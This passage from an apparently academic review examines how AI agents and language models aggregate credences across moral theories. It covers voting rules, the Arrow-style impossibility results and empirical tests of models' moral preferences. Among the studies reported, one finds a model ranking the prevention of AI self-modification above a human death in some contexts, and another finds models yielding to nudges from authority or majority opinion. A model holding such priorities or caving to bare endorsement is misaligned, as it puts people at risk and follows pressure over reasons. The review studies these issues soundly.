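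Eckersley proposes leaving some of the comparisons uncertain and proves that at least two in the cycle must be. If only one were uncertain, the others would settle it by transitivity. In the hiring cycle, an assistant that ranks A above B and B above C must rank A above C, so it cannot leave the comparison between A and C open. It can therefore keep only one of its three pairwise results. If it keeps A above B, it can rule out B but cannot choose between A and C.

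He argues that neither a parliament of theories nor a fixed exchange rate between objectives escapes the theorems, and that learning the objective from people doesn't help if their own choices between pairs of outcomes form a cycle. A decision-support system can use uncertainty about its objective to decide when to consult a person, but an autonomous agent that has to act immediately still needs a way to choose.

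### Trolley problems on a grid

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that Bogosian provided no algorithms or experiments. They built agents using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Each moral theory has its own reward, and the credence in each theory is fixed in advance.

The agents move around a small grid while a runaway trolley heads for one to ten people. In the simplest version, an agent can stand on a switch to divert the trolley into one bystander. Other versions let the agent push a large man onto the track, sometimes after lying to a guard who protects him, or trigger a "doomsday" event that harms many people. The agents have credence in utilitarianism, which counts everyone harmed, and in a form of deontology that counts only harm the agent causes.

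Ecoffet and Lehman first confirm that expected choiceworthiness depends on the theories' units. Suppose the agent has equal credence in the two theories, and deontology scores doing nothing at 0. If deontology scores diverting the trolley at −1, the agent diverts it when X is more than 2, but if the score is −10, the agent diverts it only when X is more than 11.

They therefore tried two methods that do not need a shared unit. In *Nash voting*, a separate neural network represents each theory. All the networks receive the same budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the program weights each vote by the credence in that network's theory. Each network learns to spend its budget to maximize its own theory's total score.

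With a single trolley problem, both networks spend everything. The theory with more credence then wins, however many people are on the track. Nash voting also failed to find compromises in a version with three options:

| Theory | Push the man | Divert the trolley into two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is 10, diverting the trolley is nearly the best option on both theories. But apart from minor artefacts, the trained agent always pushed the man or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence.

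Tactical voting causes both failures. When a second trolley problem with unknown stakes followed the first, the networks saved some of their votes if the first had low stakes. When the networks had no information during training about which theory they would face, the agent sometimes chose the compromise.

*Variance voting* prevents tactical voting by calculating the votes from the theories' scores. It divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues proposed for single decisions. Normalising the scores separately for each choice between two options would again let the more credible theory win regardless of the stakes. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore average the variance over all the situations the agent meets, which resembles the broad version of normalisation.

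We can see the effect by reducing each episode to a single choice, with equal credences and X equally likely to take any value from 1 to 10. In this case, the agent diverts the trolley into one bystander if X is more than about 6.2. In the three-option version with X at 10, diverting the trolley scores 0.71, pushing the man 0.04 and doing nothing −0.75. The trained agents behaved similarly, responding to the stakes and choosing the compromise when the credences were close.

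Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added the doomsday option to the simplest version of the trolley problem, but Nash voting was not affected. Doomsday scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology, so it ranks last under both and the agent never chooses it. However, adding it spreads out the utilitarian scores much more than the deontological ones, which weakens the utilitarian vote for diverting the trolley. In the simplified calculation with X at 10, the credence in utilitarianism needed for diverting the trolley rises from about 37% to about 78%.

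Ecoffet and Lehman could have deleted doomsday from the list, but they see no obvious way to extend this fix to harder cases. They connect the problem to Arrow's theorem, because variance voting satisfies the Pareto condition and so must violate independence. However, the condition they tested concerns adding an option, so it is closer to contraction consistency than to Arrow's independence condition. They suspect that Nash voting satisfies independence and violates Pareto, but have no proof.

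An agent that makes decisions in sequence also faces a problem that the philosophical literature rarely discusses. Scoring an action under one theory requires a forecast of what the agent will do next, which depends on all the theories together. Q-learning, a standard learning method, would instead assume for each theory that the agent follows that theory alone from then on. An agent trained this way might lie to the guard because utilitarianism favours pushing the man, and then not push him because deontology determines its next action. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore train each theory's forecasts on the actions the agent actually takes.

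They reject choosing a theory by lottery at every step, because an agent that draws often enough will eventually act on a dangerous theory. If a theory with a credence of 0.001 favours shutting down the internet forever, the chance of drawing it at least once in 1,000 steps is about 63%. This objection also applies to the lotteries discussed in the previous section, unless the agent draws only once. Even then, the risk could accumulate across many agents that each make one draw.

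These experiments used two theories and one training run per setting, and Nash voting was often unstable. The experiments show that the failures can happen, but not how common they would be in realistic tasks.

### Credences that depend on the situation

In all the methods so far, an agent's credence in a theory is the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let it vary. They start from the proportion of people who favour each theory when asked about simplified cases, then adjust these figures to the situation. For example, an agent with little time to predict consequences might give less weight to utilitarianism, and one in an unforeseen situation might give less weight to fixed rules.

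One example is a firefighting robot in a hospital in a country under military blockade. It can save either one unconscious patient or a supply of insulin that many patients may need if the blockade continues. The robot has little computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable.

In the first version, utilitarianism has a credence of 0.6 and scores the insulin at 1 and the patient at 0. Deontology has a credence of 0.4 and scores them at 0 and 3. The patient wins 1.2 to 0.2 after the adjustment, but would also have won without it, 1.2 to 0.6.

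The adjustment does change the decision in their other version. Here the rival to ordinary (act) utilitarianism is two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient but not the insulin. For each option, the robot multiplies a theory's credence by 0.1 if the theory relies on unreliable calculations, and then rescales the credences to add up to 1:

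| Theory | Credence for insulin | Score for insulin | Credence for patient | Score for patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

Both theories rank the insulin higher, but the robot saves the patient. This violates weak Pareto, the condition that ordinary expected choiceworthiness satisfies most easily. Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen with a broad class of aggregation rules whenever one theory's score for the worse option exceeds another theory's score for the better one. Here, two-level utilitarianism gives the patient 3 and act utilitarianism gives the insulin 1, so the patient can score higher overall if the robot puts enough weight on two-level utilitarianism when scoring the patient and on act utilitarianism when scoring the insulin.

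They defend the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their illustration, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of men than of women, although each department admitted women at a higher rate, because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to enter. But this comparison seems to support the opposite conclusion, because the departments' separate figures were the better guide to how Berkeley treated women. Those figures correspond to the separate theories, which both favour the insulin.

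The verdict also depends on each theory's zero point, which an interval-scale theory does not fix. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 and 0. The theory is unchanged, but the insulin now wins 1 to 0. Subtracting a constant could not change the verdict if each theory had the same credence for every option.

Uncertainty about the blockade is factual, so the robot could account for it by averaging each theory's scores over the ways the blockade might develop. If the patient then ranked above the insulin on both theories, the robot could save the patient without overruling either theory.

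### A moral penalty in admissions and loans

A model can also use the theories' weights while it learns from data. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) give each decision an ethics score, a weighted sum of features linked to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. The user chooses the weights, for example 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to favour consequentialism.

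They then add a penalty to the quantity that a neural network is trained to minimise. The penalty adapts *expected shortfall*, a finance measure of the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. It is meant to make the network avoid the morally worst decisions while leaving most others unchanged.

They tested the method on 770 university applications, some of them artificially generated, and 32,582 loan applications:

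| Method | Accuracy on admissions | Accuracy on loans |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with no moral component | 98.30% | 91.94% |
| Penalty on the worst 5% of cases | 97.38% | 91.03% |
| Penalty on the worst 8% of cases | 94.11% | 89.01% |
| Penalty on all cases | 58.16% | 79.46% |
| Ethics score overrides the network | 57.86% | 69.46% |

Aijaz and colleagues present this as a trade-off between performance and ethical competence, but they measure only performance. They assume that overriding the network makes it most ethical. The small loss of accuracy in the second row could therefore mean that the network became more ethical while staying nearly as accurate, or that the penalty changed almost nothing. The published formula does not show how the penalty depends on the network's predictions, so readers can't use it to tell which explanation is right. It also divides by zero in the setting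 that covers all cases.

A weighted sum of this kind needs a common scale for the theories. The method sets one implicitly when it rescales the features, but its designers do not defend that scale or discuss the impossibility results.

### Weights that do not express doubt

Some recent designs use weights that look like credences but have a different meaning. In *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) represent each moral dilemma as a distribution over theories, with weights on consequentialism, virtue ethics and deontology that add up to 1. They collected 450 cases, 30 for each of 15 more specific theories, such as rule utilitarianism and the ethics of care. Most came from a dataset of online discussions, and they used DeepSeek, a language model, to help write more cases for theories that had too few.

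Their classifier picked the labelled theory 88.89% of the time. Without the weights on the three broad theories, accuracy fell to 85.56%. Every accuracy they report is a multiple of 1/90, which suggests a test set of 90 cases. If so, the weights added only three correct answers.

These weights measure how well a theory fits a case. A dilemma about a broken promise may fit deontology very well, but this gives an agent no reason to think deontology is true. The system also has no aggregation rule. As its designers acknowledge, it does not resolve conflicts between theories, so an agent cannot yet use it to decide what to do.

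An agent that did treat such outputs as credences would have to be careful about their calibration. The designers found the classifier's distributions too spread out and sharpened them with a standard adjustment. The same adjustment would change credences of 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275 to about 0.53, 0.23 and 0.23. The first theory would then hold more than half the total credence, making it a dictator under credence-weighted majority, even though the agent had learned nothing new about ethics.

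In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) holds that several conflicting moral considerations can be valid at once, and rejects the idea that moral disagreement is mainly uncertainty about which theory is correct. He uses a credence to represent how strongly a consideration counts. He proposes a system based on language models but has not built or tested it.

The system would first exclude arguments that fall below a universal moral threshold. For example, it would exclude the argument, held by some deontologists, that it is wrong to sacrifice one person even to save a million. Within that limit, it would learn from a community's judgments how much weight to give each consideration. A slower model would deliberate and train a faster one for urgent decisions.

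Before weighing anything, the slower model would look for an option that avoids the conflict. If one patient wants a breeze and another is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse could place a quiet fan near the first instead of opening a window. This is a sensible step that the voting rules lack, since they take the list of options as given. When no such option exists, the system must choose the action with the strongest reasons behind it, but Yaacov leaves open how to choose when the reasons' weights are close or contested.

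His pluralism also makes Arrow's non-dictatorship condition harder to give up, because a rule that always follows one valid consideration ignores others that really matter.

### Who sets the weights, the theories and the scores

An aggregation rule can only combine the numbers it receives, and these designs obtain them in very different ways:

| Design | What the weights mean | Who sets the weights | Source of the scores |
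|---|---|---|---|
| Ecoffet and Lehman | Degrees of belief | The designer, or a survey | Written by the designers |
| Szabo and Modgil | Shares of people, adjusted to context | People's answers to simplified cases | Left open |
| Aijaz and colleagues on admissions and loans | The user's preferred moral outlook | The user | Formulas written by hand |
| Aijaz and colleagues on the 450 cases | How well a theory fits a case | DeepSeek, then a trained classifier | None |
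| Yaacov | The strength of considerations | Learned from judgments, but whose is left open | Arguments from language models |

None of these agents works out its own credences from the arguments for each theory. Ecoffet and Lehman describe this as an ambitious goal for later research. Their agents can act on new credences without retraining, but someone else has to supply those credences.

How the designer divides up the theories can also decide the outcome. Ecoffet and Lehman considered a version of Nash voting in which credence determines a theory's budget and a vote's strength is the square root of what the theory spends. With credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, diverting the trolley wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If the designer splits deontology into two variants with credences of 0.2 each, and both still recommend doing nothing, their combined vote is 0.89 and doing nothing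 wins. They avoid this by giving every theory the same budget and multiplying its votes by its credence.

The scores also depend on which features are assigned to each moral theory. In the admissions study, the features for deontology measure intention, and those for virtue ethics measure the principles that a decision upholds or violates. The study of 450 cases, which has the same first author, does the reverse. If a user gives deontology a weight of 0.6 and virtue ethics 0.1, and an applicant scores 0.2 for intention and 0.9 for principles, these features add 0.21 to the ethics score under the admissions study's scheme and 0.56 under the other. The admissions study acknowledges that another user might map the features differently without being wrong.

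When the weights represent shares of people, as in Szabo and Modgil's design, the system aggregates people's views with a method that philosophers developed for one agent's moral uncertainty. If 60% of people accept utilitarianism, that alone does not justify a credence of 0.6 in it, since popular theories can be false. Some defences of the aggregation rules also fail when the weights represent people. MacAskill and colleagues could set aside strategic voting under the Borda rule because theories do not misreport their rankings, but people can.

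Suppose a company uses the Borda rule to combine the views of 100 people, divided 30, 30 and 40 among the hiring assistant's three rankings. As before, C wins if everyone is honest. But if the 30 people who rank the applicants A > B > C claim to rank them B > A > C, B wins instead of C, their least favorite.

Language models increasingly supply the numbers these agents use. DeepSeek provided the theory weights for the 450 cases. The designers treated its answers as correct after an expert check showed that they agreed with human annotators more closely than other models' answers did. Yaacov describes a 2025 system by Dubey and colleagues that scores every possible action from five fixed moral perspectives, briefly explains each score in writing, and then combines the scores. The scores affect how the system pursues its goal, but not whether it should pursue the goal.

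## Whether a language model has moral credences to aggregate

Every method so far needs a credence in each moral theory and a ranking or set of scores from each. In the agents designed by Szabo and Modgil and by Ecoffet and Lehman, someone supplies a list of credences. A language model, which generates text by predicting what comes next, contains no such list. When asked whom to hire, it may name applicant C and give reasons, but its answer doesn't show whether anything in the model functions as a credence of 0.4 in consequentialism. Researchers have to infer this, mostly from patterns in the model's answers.

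### Whether the choices form a ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options. Larger models had firmer preferences, and among the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle. A single score for each outcome, plus random noise, predicted the larger models' choices well.

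Those models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, but newer ones give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to the choices that seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, made about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and the choices passed checks for transitivity.

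These figures partly reflect how researchers treat the order of the options. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option was labelled A. It took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000 in both orders, so Mazeika and colleagues plausibly read the first result as indifference and scored it as a tie. But this treatment can hide a serious fault. Suppose a hiring assistant always picks the applicant whose file it opens first. Averaging over both orders would score it as indifferent between all the applicants, with no cycles in its preferences, even though the order of the files decides every hire.

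The largest challenge to the idea of a stable ranking comes from changing the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They collected 122,500 choices from each model, covering 50 outcomes. The overall rankings barely changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

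Some of these changes affected serious choices. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when the task was a video script and for none in the other contexts. It was also the most sensitive to context of the five models, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, so greater capability does not seem to remove the problem.

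Trhlik and colleagues also compared the sizes of the scores, with "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio between the two scores was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. Much of this variation would not affect a method that uses only rankings, but it would affect expected choiceworthiness. In the hiring assistant's table of scores, multiplying non-consequentialism's scores by 2.47 is enough to move the job from A to B.

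A change in the model's prediction of what the user expects could explain part of the effect. Someone who asks for a Reddit post may want the opinions of a typical Reddit user, and the experiment does not distinguish this from a change in the model's preferences.

### Wording, order and indecision

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested verdicts on everyday conflicts. They took 2,939 posts from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then changed how each post told the story while keeping the conflict the same:

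| Change | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None, the same question again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| Small edits, such as a different trivial detail | 7.5% |
| A different point of view, such as third-person narration | 24.3% |

The small edits had no clear effect beyond the models' ordinary variation. Changing the point of view did have an effect, but this may be reasonable, since a reader might trust a neutral narrator more than someone defending himself.

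Changes in the verdict are harder to excuse when they result from changing the instructions, because instructions contain no information about the conflict. When the researchers asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, the verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. The verdicts changed most often when the model had blamed nobody.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked models of the same period which of two patients should receive a kidney. Reversing the order of the patients changed the choice in five of 14 cases for Claude 3.5 Haiku and in one for GPT-4o, but in none for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so order effects are not inevitable.

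In another experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking and general health. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, so age acted much like a dictator in Arrow's theorem, with the criteria as the voters. GPT-4o gave drinking priority over age when its earlier answers remained in the conversation, but gave age strict priority when each question came in a fresh conversation.

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models flip a coin. People chose to flip in cases of every kind, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, made four open models choose the coin more often, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the human participant had made a decision.

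A model that always gives the same answer may still be uncertain. If the hiring assistant applies the Borda rule, it picks C every time, whether its credence in consequentialism is 0.4 or 0.9. So researchers can't read a model's credences directly from how often it gives each answer.

### Telling aggregation from noise

Suppose a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It might be combining several moral considerations by majority, which is how the hiring assistant's cycle arose. It might also have one consistent ranking and make random mistakes. Asking each question many times helps to distinguish these explanations, because they predict different frequencies:

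| How the model answers | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, C > A > B, with random error | 70% | At most 30% | 70% | At most 170% |
| Draws one theory for each answer, in proportion to credence | 70% | 60% | 70% | 200% |
| Takes a credence-weighted majority for each answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 300% |

The first row assumes that the random error is independent and equally large for every applicant. C, ranked first, must then beat B, ranked last, at least as often as C beats A or A beats B. Statisticians call this property *strong stochastic transitivity*.

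If the model instead draws a theory at random for each answer, like the random dictator in the bargaining models, every answer comes from a consistent ranking, and the cycle appears only when the answers are tallied. The rates at which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot add up to more than 200%, because a single ranking can agree with at most two of these preferences. A higher total rules out both a single noisy ranking and a lottery over rankings. It is consistent with a majority vote, but also with a model that attends to different features in each comparison.

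*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested seven open models for strong stochastic transitivity. One task used 50 characters from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. The models compared every pair of characters under four wordings and in both orders. In nearly every combination of model and task, violations of this condition were larger than a single ranking with random error could explain. The violations remained when each wording and order was analyzed separately.

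A weakness of the test is that it assumes errors are equally large for every option. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted lets some scores be noisier than others, and that alone can violate strong stochastic transitivity. But noise of this kind cannot make the majority choices form a cycle, and such cycles do occur. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

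Chawla and colleagues then fitted several weighted rankings to each model's answers. In most cases these predicted new comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest improvements on the moral dilemmas and on a factual task about isotope half-lives. The effective number of rankings behind the moral choices ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.89 figure is doubtful because the method allowed at most five rankings and became less reliable with five when the researchers tested it on artificial data.

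Multiple rankings in a model's answers do not necessarily reflect multiple moral theories. It took about 4.5 rankings to describe Qwen 2.5 14B's answers about half-lives, which involve no moral disagreement. In a task about city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 American cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items. They also acknowledge that errors that affect several comparisons together could look like multiple rankings.

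An experiment could distinguish moral theories from confusion by giving the model a good argument for consequentialism. If the rankings belong to theories in which the model has something like credence, the argument should increase the weight on one ranking without changing the rankings themselves. It should not have this effect if the model is persistently confused about old women or athletes. Examining the models' written reasoning and internal activity, as Chawla and colleagues suggest, would also help.

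### Looking for credences in ethical theories

Most studies that ask models about ethical theories have not measured credence. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to describe how they process moral questions and to place themselves within three ethical frameworks, but a model's description of itself may not match how it decides. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scored nine families of models on five virtues, and the rankings were 90.3% consistent across repeated runs. These profiles are fairly stable, but a high score for courage does not show that a model believes virtue ethics is true. The weights that Aijaz and colleagues gave their 450 cases describe the cases, not a model's beliefs.

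The other input, each theory's ranking, may be unstable too. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, had three small open models answer moral questions from the standpoint of deontology, utilitarianism or virtue ethics. For each scenario and theory, they asked three versions of the question and translated the answers into statements about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The share of pairs of these answers that contradicted each other ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario.

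These results may overstate the problem, because the versions of a question raised slightly different moral tensions, so some differences between answers could be legitimate, and because AI agents did part of the translation. But if even some of the contradictions are real, they create a difficulty that doesn't arise in the philosophical literature. Hurley argued that a moral theory's ranking of the same options cannot change, but a language model's account of the theory can, so an aggregation rule might receive a different set of rankings each time, even if the model's credences in the theories are fixed.

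It is easy to ask a model for a number between 0 and 1, but several further checks would be needed before treating that number as a credence:

- The numbers for rival theories should add up to 1 and stay roughly the same under different wordings.
- Dividing utilitarianism into two versions should not change its total.
- A relevant argument should move the numbers, and an irrelevant remark should not.
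- Together with the theories' rankings, the numbers should predict the model's verdicts under some aggregation rule.

The last check is the hardest, because researchers don't know which rule, if any, the model follows. Until models pass tests like these, an AI that uses the methods in this literature needs credences from another source.

### Where the leanings come from

Pretraining is one of three main human sources of a language model's moral leanings. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by millions of people with incompatible values. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested that this was because their training text overlapped. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different contexts draw on different parts of the training text. Both explanations are plausible but remain hypotheses.

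Human raters are another source. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, and use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a single score. Further training steers the language model towards answers with high scores. The standard way to fit the scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their scores.

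Fitting a reward model to raters' comparisons can settle a moral disagreement without anyone deciding how to settle it. Suppose 100 raters hold the hiring assistant's three rankings, divided 30, 30 and 40, and compare every pair of applicants equally often. Their majority votes form the familiar cycle, but the model gives each applicant a single score, and such scores cannot form a cycle. Because all pairs appear equally often, the fitted scores rank the applicants by total wins. These equal the Borda totals, 110 for C, 100 for A and 90 for B, so the reward model ranks the applicants C > A > B.

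Now suppose the raters compare B with C three times as often as either of the other pairs. The best-fitting scores then give B > A > C, the reverse order. The order changes because the developer showed the raters a different mix of questions, even though their views stayed the same.

Developers can also make the aggregation explicit. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly in which six citizens voted on each question, and trained a small Llama model to match the vote shares. The trained model then answered without a vote. Another language model played the citizens, using profiles from the American census, so the resulting views reflected human views only indirectly.

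The remaining source is written principles. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to treat moral questions much like unsettled empirical ones, and to hold calibrated uncertainty across different views instead of adopting a fixed framework. Where ethical traditions disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to favour cooperation, compromise and conduct that a wide range of people could accept. It also tells Claude to keep a strong default towards conventional behaviour and to treat a conclusion that seriously conflicts with widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

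The constitution calls for something like credences, but it gives no numbers and no rule for combining them. Calibration is also hard to check. A forecaster can count how often it rains after a 70% forecast, but credences in moral theories have no known answers to be compared with. The default towards convention limits the influence of improbable theories with enormous stakes, though it does so by appealing to what people generally accept.

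OpenAI's Model Spec, its guidelines for model behavior, puts more weight on presenting the disagreement. Under its 2025 versions, the assistant should describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several, and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. This works for an assistant that informs a user who then decides, but it is less helpful for an agent that must itself choose whom to hire. The two criteria can also conflict, since a widely accepted view may have weak evidence.

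### Whether a human origin matters

These sources support an argument that a model's "own" moral judgment is already an aggregation of human views. Training combines the opinions of writers, raters and developers into one set of dispositions. How much each opinion counts depends on factors such as how often it appears in the text, whom the developer hired as raters and which pairs those raters saw. If the argument is right, a model's judgment between moral theories would be the result of combining these people's opinions using weights that nobody has stated.

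The Moral Machine data suggest how training could hide such a vote. Chawla and colleagues found that about 59% of the human choices fitted a ranking that protected children and pregnant women, while 26% fitted one that protected people of high status. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which correlated at 0.68 with the larger human group's. Training that keeps a majority's view and drops a minority's could explain why Gemma's judgments look like those of one coherent agent. A reader who saw only those judgments could not tell that the minority existed.

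The reply is that a judgment's origin does not settle whether it is well reasoned. A human judge also gets her moral views from parents, teachers and books, and we assess her rulings by the reasons for them. A sound argument for giving animals moral weight is still sound if a model first learned it from a student's essay. A model might also detect that a popular view rests on a factual mistake and reject the view, which a vote among the people who hold it would not do.

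This reply is right about origins, but it shows only that a model's judgment could be well reasoned. An actual verdict is well reasoned only if reasons affect it more than mere endorsement does. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested models with nudges such as appeals to authority or majority opinion. Even when models had been more than 90% confident in their original answers, they gave way to strong nudges in 41.2% of moral cases, compared with 19.3% of factual ones. The analysis was exploratory and covered seven models. An expert's opinion can be some evidence, in ethics as elsewhere, but a model that yields this often to a bare endorsement is still taking in other people's views when it decides.

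## Whether one AI's judgment is less arbitrary than aggregating people's views

Before an AI can follow society's views, its designers must decide whose views to include, how to find out what those people think, and how to combine the answers. Seth Baum calls these decisions standing, measurement and aggregation. Different decisions produce different "views of society", and he thinks none of them is neutral. Society can't make these decisions for the designers, because its answer would depend on whom they asked and how. For example, women in the United States first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

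A further problem is that people who know an AI will combine their views may misstate them. An AI could instead adjudicate, settling moral disagreements by its own credences and reasoning. It would poll nobody, so it may seem to avoid all four problems.

### Who counts

Designers who poll people have to decide whether to include children, and whether anyone should speak for animals and future generations. Baum notes that about a quarter of all people are under 15, and that future generations could vastly outnumber everyone now alive. If AIs had votes, someone could make enough copies of one AI to outvote humanity.

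An AI that adjudicates between moral theories doesn't have to decide who votes, but its theories still raise questions about who counts. For example, we can't apply utilitarianism to climate policy without specifying whether the welfare of future people counts. Baum thinks such questions can matter more than whether an AI follows society or a fixed ethical view. The AI can handle them better, because it can divide its credence between a utilitarianism that includes future people and one that doesn't, then change the division when it meets a good argument. Creating a million new supporters of a theory also does no harm here, because it doesn't improve the arguments for the theory.

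The AI still has to decide which considerations to include, and this can settle a case. Baum and Slavkovik score the two options for the "Napalm Girl" photograph like this:

| Consideration | Remove the post | Keep the post |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | Neutral | + |
| It is historically important | − | + |

Keeping the post has two favourable marks and removing it has one. Baum and Slavkovik also mention that the photograph shows a living private individual, but they don't score this. If it counts for removal and against keeping, the options tie at two favourable marks each. So the AI must decide whether this is a separate consideration or already part of the concern about the child's dignity.

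Some people also have more influence over the AI than others. Baum says that when one person chooses an AI's ethics, only that person has standing. An AI that forms its own credences is in a better position, but writers, raters and developers shaped how it forms them.

### How views are measured

Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much people discount future gains and losses, with annual rates ranging from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm in 50 years counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. The studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but much of the variation seems to come from the methods. Different methods can also give different answers for the same person. If an environmentalist likes to drive fast, a car that learns from her driving will speed, while a car that gives her a questionnaire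 will save energy.

A single AI can be inconsistent in the same way. As the previous section described, language models often change their moral verdicts when researchers rearrange the instructions. Anyone who wants to know such a model's view has to choose how to ask, just as the car's designers do.

However, an AI that finds a conflict in its own judgments can check which one has better reasons behind it. Survey researchers can't do this for their respondents without replacing what they said with a guess about what they would say. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something like this in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an advanced AI would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as it is.

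Baum objects that designers would have to choose whether these imagined people reflect alone or in groups, and for how long. He also doubts that reflection always improves people's views. The philosopher David Benatar argues carefully that bringing people into existence can harm them but cannot benefit them, which implies that humanity should die out. An AI that reasons about ethics could likewise follow a series of plausible steps to a conclusion that almost everyone rejects. The measurement problem is therefore smaller for a single judge only if its reasoning reliably resolves its inconsistencies.

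### Which rule combines them

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 4 | A > C > B |
| 9 | B > C > A |
| 4 | C > A > B |
| 2 | C > B > A |

Three well-known rules select three different winners:

- The Borda rule gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins.
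- *Instant runoff* repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. It removes C, and A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked Pairs finds a cycle in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It ignores the narrowest victory, which leaves B > C > A.

Now suppose the table describes a single AI, with each voter standing for 1/23 of its credence. The arithmetic is the same, so the AI has the same choice between three winners.

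Updating consistency, the condition MacAskill and colleagues use against Condorcet methods, can narrow the choice. Suppose the AI finds new support for the theory that ranks C > A > B and raises that theory's weight from 4 to 8, while the other theories keep their relative weights. Instant runoff now removes A first and ranks C > B > A. Instant runoff previously ranked A above B, as does the theory that gained support, so it violates the condition.

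Scoring rules satisfy updating consistency, but they disagree with one another. If first place is worth 1 point, second place s points and last place nothing, the totals are

A: 8 + 4s  B: 9 + 6s  C: 6 + 13s

C wins if s is more than 3/7, and B wins if it is less. The Borda rule sets s at 1/2, slightly above that threshold, but the argument for 1/2 assumes an attitude to risk that ordinal theories can't support. If the theories also measure the gaps between options, the AI can use expected choiceworthiness, but must then choose a scale.

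An AI that weighs each case on its merits, as a human judge does, still follows a rule in Arrow's sense if its verdicts depend in a stable way on its credences and the theories' rankings, even if nobody has written the rule down. If its verdicts don't depend on them in a stable way, the AI may decide identical cases differently. Choosing a rule is therefore about as serious a problem for a single judge as for an electorate.

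### Whether anyone can misreport

Suppose three people rate an AI's answer out of 10. One thinks it deserves a 3 and the others think it deserves a 6, so the average of their honest ratings is 5. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the first person can lower the average to 4 by reporting a 0. If the AI uses the median instead, the result is 6 whether or not she lies. The median removes the incentive to lie if each person only wants the result to be as close as possible to the rating she thinks is right.

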